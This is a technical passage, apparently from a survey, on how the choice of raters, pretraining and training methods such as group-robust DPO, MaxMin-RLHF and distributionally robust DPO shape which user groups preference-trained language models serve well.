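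Nash learning avoids the worst of this by not using scores. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against any other policy allowed by the KL limit. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that replacing the limit with a KL penalty leaves exactly one equilibrium policy. Without a penalty, any mixture of grams and cups qualifies in the recipe example, because the two tie and both beat ounces.

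Average benefit doesn't measure how evenly the benefit is shared. If the two groups in the recipe example care equally strongly, a policy that always writes grams has a distortion of 1, the best possible value, even though half of the users almost never get what they want. Gölz and colleagues accept that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for a good model.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) measured how training affects different groups, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings and trained policies that serve everyone the same mixture of coffees. Compared with serving the coffees at random, training raised the average benefit but lowered the benefit to several groups. After Nash learning, the worst-off group received 78% of the benefit its own best mixture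 would have given it (a distortion of 1.28), compared with 89% under random serving (a distortion of 1.12).

These people came from the same source in training and testing, so a skewed sample wasn't the cause. However, the researchers deliberately included groups whose tastes differed from the average, and they didn't test RLHF or DPO.

### The case for following a majority

A model that gives everyone the same answer can't satisfy people who want opposite things. In the simplest example, from Brodkey and colleagues, two equally large groups each get a benefit of 1 from their preferred answer and 0 from the other group's. Any policy that treats all users alike gives an average benefit of one half, whatever mixture of the two answers it uses, and only a policy that can tell the groups apart does better.

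When one group is larger, following the majority satisfies more people than the alternatives do. Suppose scale owners make up 60% of users and the labels come from a representative sample, so 58% of labels favour grams. The table shows how often each policy gives people the version they would choose.

| Policy | All users | Scale owners | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes grams | 58% | 90% | 10% |
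| Writes grams 58% of the time, matching the labels | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Writes grams half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On this view, preference collapse isn't always a fault. A policy that matches the split in people's preferences often gives cups to people who own a scale and grams to people who don't, and it satisfies 7 percentage points fewer people than majority rule. Users may also find it odd if the units change every time they ask.

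The distortion results also give some support for favouring the majority. Nash learning favours answers that win head-to-head comparisons, and no other method can guarantee a higher average benefit from one comparison per user. And it's not obvious that people who care more should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

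But this defence requires a real majority of the people the model serves. In the original example, 74% of the labels favoured grams, but only half of the users did, so a company couldn't justify the result by majority rule. The defence is also weaker when the same people lose every time. If majorities vary from one prompt to the next, most users get their way on most prompts. But if the same 40% are outvoted on units, spices, portion sizes and cooking times, the model serves them badly on all of these, even though each decision looks reasonable on its own.

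Some disagreements can be resolved without favoring one group. A recipe can list both grams and cups, which might satisfy nearly everyone, but a model is unlikely to learn this from comparisons in which no recipe did so. The model could also ask what equipment the user has. These solutions don't work when people disagree about whether the model should answer at all, or when an answer that one group finds respectful offends another.

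Mathematics can show how much each group loses under each policy, but only after someone decides which people count. A company might count its current customers, everyone who could use the model, or people who never use it but are affected by its answers. Mathematics can't determine whether an overall gain of 7 points justifies leaving two in five users with a 10% chance of getting what they want. A developer who accepts that trade for recipe units might reasonably reject it for medical advice, and would then need a method that trains for the worst-served group instead of the average.

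## Evidence that trained models favour some groups

The recipe example shows what training can do with a skewed sample, but not how often or how badly this happens in practice. To show that a real model favours some groups because of who rated its answers, researchers need evidence that groups rate the same answers differently, that training on those ratings reproduces the difference in the model, and that the model works less well for some people as a result. The surveys and datasets described earlier support the first claim, though most of the differences they found were modest. There is less evidence for the other two, partly because few researchers have trained models on different people's ratings and compared the results.

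### Training on different people's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to gender-related prompts. The answers came from a model without safety filtering, which was sometimes instructed to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants used a five-point scale to show how much they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotyped, emotionally aware, sensitive or helpful, which produced 27,375 ratings.

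Groups differed on some of these questions. Men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. On emotional awareness, Black participants' odds of giving a higher rating were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' odds were 27% higher than liberals'. The paper describes such figures as if the ratings themselves differed by these percentages, which makes the differences sound larger than they are. If 40% of White participants agreed that an answer was emotionally aware, 44% higher odds would mean that 49% of Black participants did. People in the same group also often disagreed.

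To test whether these differences carry over to trained models, the researchers used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a separate copy of each model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in every comparison. GPT-4o-mini then scored what the models wrote.

| Source of the ratings | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
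| Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points higher |
| White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points higher |
| Women instead of men | Toxicity | 3.4 points lower |

All three differences were statistically significant, and the effects were specific to the quality people had rated. Training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's, for example, made no detectable difference to emotional awareness.

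The result is good evidence that changing the raters changes the model, but chance may have contributed more than the significance tests suggest. The study had 138 Black participants, who could supply at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over 1,761 answers. The training sets from Black and White raters therefore probably covered largely different answers. If one set happened to contain more useful examples, the effect would look consistent across all seven models. Training on two random halves of the same group's ratings would show how large a difference chance alone can produce.

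Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. DPO learns from which of two answers received the higher rating, so raising every rating by the same amount would not change the training comparisons. The difference in the groups' average ratings therefore can't explain the result. Either the groups ranked some answers differently or their training sets differed by chance.

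A lower score doesn't show that a model serves anyone worse, either. Two human experts agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but they may not share the standards of the people whose ratings trained the model. A model could score poorly because it learned what Black participants consider emotionally aware, and that differs from what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. Testing this would require both groups to rate both models' answers.

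The prompts were also narrow. Ali and colleagues kept to one theme so that differences in topic wouldn't be mistaken for differences in judgement. But their examples include hostile questions about women, and men and women may disagree more about these than about recipes or tax forms.

### How much the choice of raters matters

Ali and colleagues also varied how they collected and combined the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating on the five-point scale lowered the models' toxicity by 24.2 points compared with no fine-tuning. The table shows how much smaller the reduction was with other choices.

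| Choice | Reduction in toxicity | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 24.2 points | |
| Average of the ratings for each answer | 22.9 points | 1.3 points |
| Every rating, agree or disagree only | 19.8 points | 4.4 points |
| Majority vote | 15.8 points | 8.4 points |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 3.9 points | 20.3 points |

By comparison, replacing women's ratings with men's led to a loss of 3.4 points. So a developer who recruited a balanced pool and then took a majority vote could lose more points than one who recruited only men and kept all their ratings.

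Some of these choices also changed the amount of training data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, so requiring agreement left only about 260. The two-way scale excluded neutral ratings. But the amount of data doesn't explain all the differences in results, because averaging did much better than majority voting even though both leave one label per answer.

The choice of raters mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness raised that score by only 8.3 points, so a 5-point difference between liberal and conservative raters is large by comparison.

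### Whose opinions reward models match

Other researchers examine whose opinions finished reward models resemble. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from surveys of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For each model, she then ranked 60 demographic groups by how closely their answers matched these percentages.

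The seven rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Agreement was strongest when the groups differed by income (0.91), political party (0.83) or age (0.80). It was much weaker for ethnicity (0.30) and almost absent for US citizenship (0.05).

In these rankings, the models best matched Americans from the South with less formal education. People with family incomes below $30,000 also ranked well, while people with strong political views and members of some religious groups ranked poorly. These results complicate the common view that models favour educated, secular and liberal people. Evidence for that view includes the Community Alignment survey, in which language models leaned heavily towards secular and self-expressive answers.

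The result may partly come from how the test measures a match. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the resulting percentages are nearly equal and will match any group whose members are evenly divided. For example, a model that gives two options 50% each is 5 points away from a group that splits 55 to 45, but 40 points away from one that splits 90 to 10, even if it has learned nothing about either group. People with strong political views probably answer more uniformly than others, which could explain some of their low ranking.

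Elle found less agreement among the models on the PRISM data, where rank correlations for different attributes ranged from 0.08 to 0.66. She also tried telling the reward models which group to answer for, but this rarely improved the match. Most of the results date from 2024. The study compared existing models without changing who had supplied their preferences, so it can show that several models share a leaning but not that their raters caused it.

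### From the reward model to the language model

A reward model's biases don't always carry over to the language model trained on its scores. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested this with Starling, a chat model built on Mistral 7B. They had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. On average, it ranked the United States above every other country except Morocco. For the countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, its ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with American adults' ranking.

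GPT-4 supplied Starling's preference data, so this leaning did not come directly from American raters, as it might appear to. If it came from people, it came through the text and feedback that shaped GPT-4 or the reward model's own starting weights. The trained language model's preferences among countries had little relation to the reward model's and stayed close to those of the original Mistral model. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a reward model has little influence on subjects that don't come up in training. This fits the equation from Im and Li, in which a comparison mainly affects prompts that the model represents as similar.

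The finished chat models had moved towards American opinion on other questions. Ryan and colleagues compared models' answers with those of survey respondents in seven countries, before and after training. The original Llama 2 matched Nigerian respondents 2.5 points better than American ones, while the chat version matched Americans 3.5 points better. Its gap in favour of Americans over Jordanians widened from 0.3 to 4.5 points. The other chat models showed similar trends, but none moved significantly towards the United States relative to Germany or Australia.

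### Dialects and languages

Agreeing with a group's opinions is different from being useful to that group. To measure usefulness, Ryan and colleagues had models guess a secret word from transcripts of a game in which one player gives another hints about the word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian speakers of English.

Before fine-tuning, the models were right about 5% to 8% of the time on every dialect. In one version of Mistral, supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 36.3 percentage points on American conversations, 27.9 on Nigerian ones and 20.3 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

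Most of the gap appeared during supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed little, so the gap doesn't show that preference data favoured Americans. Accuracy rose for all three groups, so none was worse off than before. Fine-tuning may have exposed an existing inequality rather than created one. A model that can barely play the game will do badly with every dialect, which hides any difference in how well it understands them. If pretraining had taught Mistral more American than Indian English, the difference might have appeared only once fine-tuning taught it to play.

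The results for other languages were more encouraging. On a reading test in nine languages, training improved most scores and significantly lowered none, although the developers were mainly building assistants for English. Ryan and colleagues attribute much of this to accidental variety in the fine-tuning data. About 13% of the examples for Tülu 2 were not in English. Only 71 of its roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. On a separate question-answering test, Bengali was the only language in which all four chat models got worse.

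Later research looked for similar gaps in reward models. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and used rules to convert the prompts and answers into African American Language. They checked whether 17 reward models still preferred the chosen answers.

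Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%. All 17 models did worse, and for 12 of them the drop was statistically significant. These are some of the results:

| Reward model | Accuracy, original text | Change, African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| BTRM, based on Qwen 2 7B | 82% | −7 points |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | 80% | −7 points |
| OffsetBias, based on Llama 3 8B | 88% | −5 points |
| InternLM2 20B | 89% | −4 points |
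| FsfairX, based on Llama 3 | 83% | −2 points (not significant) |
| Unified Feedback, based on Mistral 7B | 74% | −1 point (not significant) |

Individual errors could be serious. For the prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred a refusal, but it preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when the same question lacked "is" and the possessive.

However, awkward text may explain some of the drop. Reviewers rated the conversion rules' output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Replacing words at random, as in the experiment described earlier, also lowers a reward model's accuracy, even though it has nothing to do with dialect.

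Tests on natural writing gave less consistent results. Mire and colleagues had 17 reward models score 2,365 human-written texts in African American Language, along with human-written mainstream versions. Six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the African American Language versions higher, and two showed no significant difference. With the machine-converted texts, all 17 had scored the mainstream versions higher. The human texts were mostly social media posts without prompts, so they are a poor test of how a reward model scores a chatbot's answers. A better test would use prompts and answers written by speakers of African American Language.

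The reward models also preferred replies in mainstream English when the prompt was in African American Language. Mire and colleagues treat this as a bias, but they cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. The reward models' preference might therefore match what some users want, though only those users can confirm it.

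Mire and colleagues suggest that African American Language is rare in preference datasets. If so, the lower accuracy is at least partly a case of prompt shift, and recruiting more Black raters might not fix it if raters still judged only mainstream prompts and answers.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a newer reward model, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, on pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. The model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt referred to a white person or a man.

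A fixed bonus of this kind need not affect the language model, because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt. But the researchers found that the reward model also gives higher scores to answers tailored to the person in the prompt. GRPO would then train the language model to answer the two versions of the prompt differently, even when the difference in race or gender should not matter.

### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

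These leanings may come less from raters than from the language model that a reward model starts from, which has already learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the starting model's influence remains after reward training.

Researchers used ten leading reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score single-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. In an earlier study, two reward models from the same developer had been trained on the same preference data, yet the one based on Llama favoured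 "Freedom" and the one based on Gemma favoured "Love".

The same difference was present in the language models themselves, even before their developers had trained them to follow instructions. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward. If Gemma gives a word probability $p$ and Llama gives it probability $q$, the word's score is

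$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The score is positive for words that Llama favours and negative for words that Gemma favours. The factor $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the results. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 comparisons between Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and the difference generally grew with model size.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two shrank over roughly the first third of training, then stopped shrinking and never closed. In other runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data produced a smaller gap, and it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both of the others even with that much data.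 Another team's pair of reward models, trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, also kept a large gap, though that team had used a method designed to preserve part of the original language model.

Unlike group shift, this kind of bias can shrink when the same people supply more comparisons. A model trained on a small preference dataset can therefore reflect both the raters' preferences and the starting model's tendencies.

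Pretraining can also influence the result through the reference policy, whose preferences partly persist after RLHF, as the recipe example showed. Correcting the reward model would not remove this influence.

The experiments by Christian and colleagues are limited as an explanation of group differences because they measured values rather than demographic groups. A preference for "Freedom" over "Love" doesn't show which users a model will serve badly. One-word answers are also very different from ordinary conversation, although earlier experiments with longer answers found similar patterns.

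Pretraining can't explain everything either. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, both copies of each model started from the same weights, so the difference between them had to come from the ratings or from chance. The evidence suggests that both the raters and the starting model matter, but not how much each affects the service different groups receive.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

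Comparing released models can't settle this, because they usually differ in both their raters and their starting models. An experiment would have to combine each starting model with each group of raters. Suppose researchers train two models on labels from older and younger people, then ask older users how often they prefer each model's answers to a fixed set of alternatives. The results might look like this:

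| | Labels from older people | Labels from younger people |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model A | 62% | 52% |
| Starting model B | 56% | 46% |

Changing the raters lowers the figure for older users by 10 points with either starting model, and changing the starting model lowers it by 6 points whichever raters supply the labels. Someone who saw only the 62% and the 46% would find a 16-point gap but couldn't tell how much of it came from the raters and how much from the starting model. The two effects might also not simply add up, for instance if model B learned older people's preferences more slowly than model A.

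Younger users would also need to judge the same models. If labels from younger people make a model 10 points worse for older users and 10 points better for younger ones, training has favoured the group that supplied the labels. If both groups like the model less, the labels were probably poor.

Both groups of raters should label the same prompts and answers, in equal numbers. Researchers should also sample each group several times, so that they can compare the difference between groups with the difference between samples from the same group. As a further check, they could repeat the experiment with more labels. The effect of the starting model should shrink as labels accumulate, while the effect of the raters should remain.

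*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) varies the raters realistically. It compares training on data from everyone in PRISM with training on data from a subset that represents the US population, and with a method based on sortition, the selection of citizens by lot. But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters also changes the questions and answers in the training data. The researchers note that these differences can alter how far training moves the model, even with the same number of training steps.

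The Community Alignment dataset may suit this purpose better, because many of its prompts have judgements from at least ten people. Researchers could divide those judgements by age or country and train several starting models on each subset. They would then have to recruit new people from every group to judge the results, since an automatic judge has its own biases.

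## Training methods that protect rare prompts and smaller groups

Ordinary preference training minimises the average loss over all comparisons, so a group or a kind of prompt with few comparisons has little influence on the result. Some methods give more weight to badly served groups. Others prepare the model for shifts that the data don't contain, or let scores differ from person to person.

### Raising the weight of the worst-served group

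In group-robust DPO, which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, training minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\, D_g)$$

where $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. The algorithm gives each group a weight $\alpha_g$ and alternates between updating the weights and updating the model on the weighted loss. If $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, the new weight is

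$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \frac{\alpha_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'} \alpha_{g'}\, e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

In the recipe example, scale owners supplied 80% of the labels, and the fitted model predicted that 74% of choices would favour grams. That prediction has a loss of 0.41 for scale owners and 1.24 for the other users. Suppose the weights start at 80% and 20%, and $\eta$ is 1. The update multiplies them by 1.50 and 3.46. After they are rescaled to sum to 100%, the weights are 63% and 37%.

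The weights keep changing until the two groups' losses are equal. Here that happens when the model predicts 50%, which gives each group a loss of 0.69. A prediction of 50% means a margin of zero, which is where DPO training begins, so the policy ends up writing grams as often as the reference policy did. Training no longer favours scale owners, but it hasn't taught the model anything useful to either group.

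Ramesh and colleagues avoid this stalemate by adding each person's group to the prompt, so the model can answer different groups differently. They prove that the ideal policy is then the same as under ordinary training, because each group can have its own best answers. The weights therefore matter mainly when a model is too small to fit every group, or when training stops before it fits them all.

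Ramesh and colleagues tested a group-robust version of IPO on real opinions by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with ordinary IPO, it lowered the loss for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave the most weight to the two countries whose answers the model had predicted worst before preference training. However, the training pairs treated a country's most popular answer as chosen and a random alternative as rejected, so people who disagreed with most of their compatriots had no influence on the result.

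A simpler correction is to weight each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. In tests on synthetic data, this helped when the groups differed only in size, but it worked less well than group-robust training when one group was also harder to learn. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their group-robust method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

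### Finding groups that nobody recorded

Group-robust DPO requires group labels, which preference datasets seldom include. *MaxMin-RLHF* infers the groups from people's choices. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. For example, one reward model might predict that a person will choose grams 90% of the time, and another might predict 10%. If someone chooses grams in seven of ten comparisons, those choices are about 6,600 times as likely under the first model as under the second. A person with only one comparison would be assigned to the wrong group one time in ten.

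The method then trains a single policy to raise the lowest average reward of any group:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and uses PPO to improve the policy for that group.

In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated 60 users from two groups, and the procedure sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. Real users would be harder to sort, because GPT-4 was following written descriptions of each group's preferences. The clusters also may not match the groups a developer wants to protect. Length was the most common source of disagreement in *Diverging Preferences*, so the procedure might well separate people who like short answers from people who like long ones, with ages and ethnicities mixed in both groups.

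The researchers repeated the test with three pairs of groups. The table shows how often the second group's simulated judge preferred each trained model to the original Tülu 2 model.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, second group outnumbered 10 to 1 | 45.1% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 52.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 60.0% | 56.0% | 55.6% |

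The last two rows give the fairest comparison, since MaxMin-RLHF also appears to have learned from equal groups. It leads by 2 to 8 points, but the test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt is worth about 2 points and the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative that needs less compute, notes that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and that training several reward models and then running reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute.

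### Noisy groups and lower averages

The group with the highest loss may be the least consistent. If the members of a third group choose recipes at random, no model can reduce their loss below 0.69, while a model that perfectly fits a group that chooses grams 90% of the time has a loss of 0.33. Group-robust DPO would therefore keep giving more weight to the random group, although its choices contain nothing to learn.

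A better measure would compare each group's loss with the lowest loss its own choices allow, much as Brodkey and colleagues compared each group's benefit with the benefit it would get from its own best mixture of coffees. But estimating that lowest loss requires repeated judgements from every group, and small groups are the least likely to have them.

Protecting the worst-served group can also lower average satisfaction. When scale owners made up 60% of users, a policy that always wrote grams satisfied 58% of users, while an even split satisfied 50%. Ramesh and colleagues offer a compromise that combines the average loss with the highest group loss:

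$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\, D_g) + \chi\, \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta;\, D_g)$$

Here $\mu_g$ is a fixed weight for each group. With two equally weighted groups and $\chi$ at 0.5, the worse-served group gets 75% of the weight in the loss. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. Experiments can measure how much each value lowers average satisfaction, but the developer still has to decide how large a drop to accept.

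### Preparing for shifts that the data don't show

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, dispense with groups altogether. Their objective is the worst average loss over all distributions $P$ within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P_0$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P:\, D(P,\,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

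where $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss on a comparison. What this protects against depends on how one measures distance. With the KL divergence, the worst distribution contains the same comparisons in different proportions. The weight of comparison $i$ is then proportional to $e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. If two comparisons have losses of 0.4 and 0.9 and $\tau$ is 0.5, they receive 27% and 73% of the weight.

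For larger models, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues used values of $\tau$ as low as 0.005. At that setting, the formula gives a comparison about 22,000 times as much weight as one whose loss is only 0.05 lower. The high-loss comparisons may come from a neglected group, but they may also be cases where a tired annotator clicked the wrong answer.

The other version uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the training examples to turn one distribution into another. It prepares for prompts and answers slightly different from those in the data. In practice, training adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

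$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell_\theta(z_i)\big\|^2}$$

The gradient measures how sharply the loss on comparison $z_i$ changes when the comparison's numerical representation changes slightly. A model that handles a question about roast chicken well but becomes unreliable when the question is about roast duck would have a large penalty. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of optimisation methods, warns that the distance between representations may not match what people consider similar. It also warns that labels can be systematically wrong and that guarding against the worst case can lower average performance.

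In a small experiment, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues trained GPT-2 on simulated preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly favoured anger. Standard DPO performed worse as the preferences shifted, while both robust versions stayed fairly steady.

Their results with Llama 3.1 8B look much more impressive, but another paper casts doubt on them. Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on different data labeled by the same reward model, and tested it on the same benchmarks.

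| Benchmark | DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | KL-robust DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62% | 75% | 75.4% |
| Difficult maths (MATH) | 3% | 22% | 19.5% |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 44% | 36% | 38.0% |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 50% | 51% | 51.1% |

Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO did about as well as the robust version in the earlier paper. That suggests much of the robust version's apparent gain came from comparing it with an unusually poor DPO run, particularly in maths. The benchmarks also measure ability rather than how well a model suits different people, so they provide little evidence about group shift.

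### Treating groups, prompts and labels separately

Jian and Yang argue that one overall limit on distance is too crude, because the mix of groups, the prompts and the labels can shift by different amounts. Their method, TPO, gives each its own limit, in a nested objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\omega}\; \sum_{g} \omega_g\, \max_{Q_g}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q_g}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

The weights $\omega$ can differ from the groups' shares of the training data by at most a set limit. If the limit is 10 percentage points and two groups supplied 80% and 20% of the comparisons, the smaller group can receive a weight of at most 30%. Within each group, $Q_g$ allows for changes in both prompts and labels. To simulate new prompts, the method shifts each prompt's internal representation in the direction that raises the loss most, then trains the model on the altered version.

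For labels, TPO assumes that up to a fraction $\rho$ of them could be reversed. If $M$ is the margin, the worst-case loss on a comparison is

$$\log\left(1+e^{-M}\right) + \rho\,\max(M,0)$$

For $\rho$ between 0 and one half, this loss is lowest at a margin of $\log\big((1-\rho)/\rho\big)$, so unlike DPO, it doesn't push the margin towards infinity. When $\rho$ is 5%, the target is 2.9, which is still a loose limit. With $\beta$ at 0.1, reaching it multiplies the odds between two answers by about six trillion, compared with 148 under IPO at the same penalty strength.

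Jian and Yang tested TPO on small models with simulated preferences about text expressing emotions. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, altered the reward function that supplied the preferences, and then made all three changes at once. Each cell shows Qwen2.5 0.5B's average accuracy at ranking answers, followed by its accuracy on the worst group.

| Test | DPO | TPO, group part only | TPO, prompt part only | Full TPO |
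|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9% / 77.8% | 84.9% / 77.3% | 85.9% / 83.8% | 87.0% / 85.1% |
| Group shift | 81.8% / 76.2% | 83.0% / 76.8% | 82.8% / 80.4% | 84.6% / 81.7% |
| Prompt shift | 83.2% / 77.0% | 83.5% / 78.3% | 84.7% / 81.1% | 85.5% / 82.6% |
| Label shift | 82.9% / 78.2% | 82.3% / 79.2% | 85.0% / 83.0% | 85.4% / 82.3% |
| All three | 82.6% / 76.4% | 82.1% / 76.1% | 84.4% / 79.7% | 85.3% / 79.9% |

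Full TPO beat DPO on every measure, by 2.7 points on average and 3.5 on the worst group when all three shifts occurred together. The group part alone, which is equivalent to group-robust DPO, barely helped the worst group even when the shift was in the mix of groups. Most of the improvement came from preparing for different prompts.

Because the "groups" in this test were clusters of similar texts rather than groups of people, the results are better evidence about rare kinds of prompt than about people with unusual preferences. On Llama 3.2 1B, TPO also had the highest average accuracy in every test, but Wasserstein-robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO when all three shifts occurred (86.7% against 87.4%). On the general benchmarks for larger models, TPO mostly scored within about a point of DPO. The clearest exception was instruction following, where the best version of TPO raised Llama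 3.1 8B's score from 75.4% to 79.6%.

TPO's error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size, so a developer with 20 comparisons from home cooks would need 16 times as many, or 320, to halve it. For ordinary DPO, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues give a bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes only four times as many. These bounds are upper limits on error, and the robust methods may learn faster than anyone has yet proved.

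### Letting scores differ between people

A single score can't represent people who want opposite things, however one weights them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of scores. For example, a recipe in grams and the same recipe in cups might have the same average score, with high scores from half the users and low scores from the other half. A recipe that listed both might have a narrower range, and a developer could choose it because few people dislike it.

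A range of scores shows that people disagree, but not which people hold which view. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) explains that the method averages over annotators' identities separately for each answer. The method therefore can't distinguish a population in which everyone is sometimes outvoted from one in which the same 40% are outvoted on units, spices and portion sizes.

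Personalised reward models keep track of each person's choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that many of them give each user a compact code or a few adjustable parts, because a complete model for each user would be impractical. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, PAL, which represents each user as a weighted mixture of shared prototypes.

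Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) introduce in *One Adapts to Any*, combines a small number of shared scoring functions $\phi_k$ with weights for each user $i$:

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Training searches for starting weights from which the model can adapt to a new person in a single step. Suppose one function scores precision, another scores ease of use, and both start with a weight of 0.5. A recipe in grams scores 2 points higher on precision than one in cups and 2 points lower on ease of use, so the model predicts a tie. If a new user chooses cups, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights to 0.4 for precision and 0.6 for ease of use. The model then predicts a 60% chance that this user will choose cups over grams.

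A developer can apply these scores without training a separate language model for each user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes having one shared model write several answers, then using the individual's reward model to pick the best. This works only if one of the answers suits the user, and Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of ordinary model answers often included none that expressed traditional values.

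### Users absent from training

The obvious way to test personalisation is on people who weren't in the training data. Cai and colleagues trained reward models on half of the users in each dataset, then adapted the models to the other half using some of those users' own choices, so the "unseen" users still supplied data. The table shows how accurately each model predicted the rest of their choices.

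| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| PAL | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, same underlying model | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer underlying model | 65.2% | 69.6% |

On PRISM, the best personalised method beat the single score by one point, and about a third of that came from a newer underlying model. *PEBS* (2026) reports 64.0% accuracy for a single pooled reward model on 278 PRISM participants excluded from its training data. PRISM participants supplied only about 19 comparisons each, so there was little data on each person. People also choose inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be.

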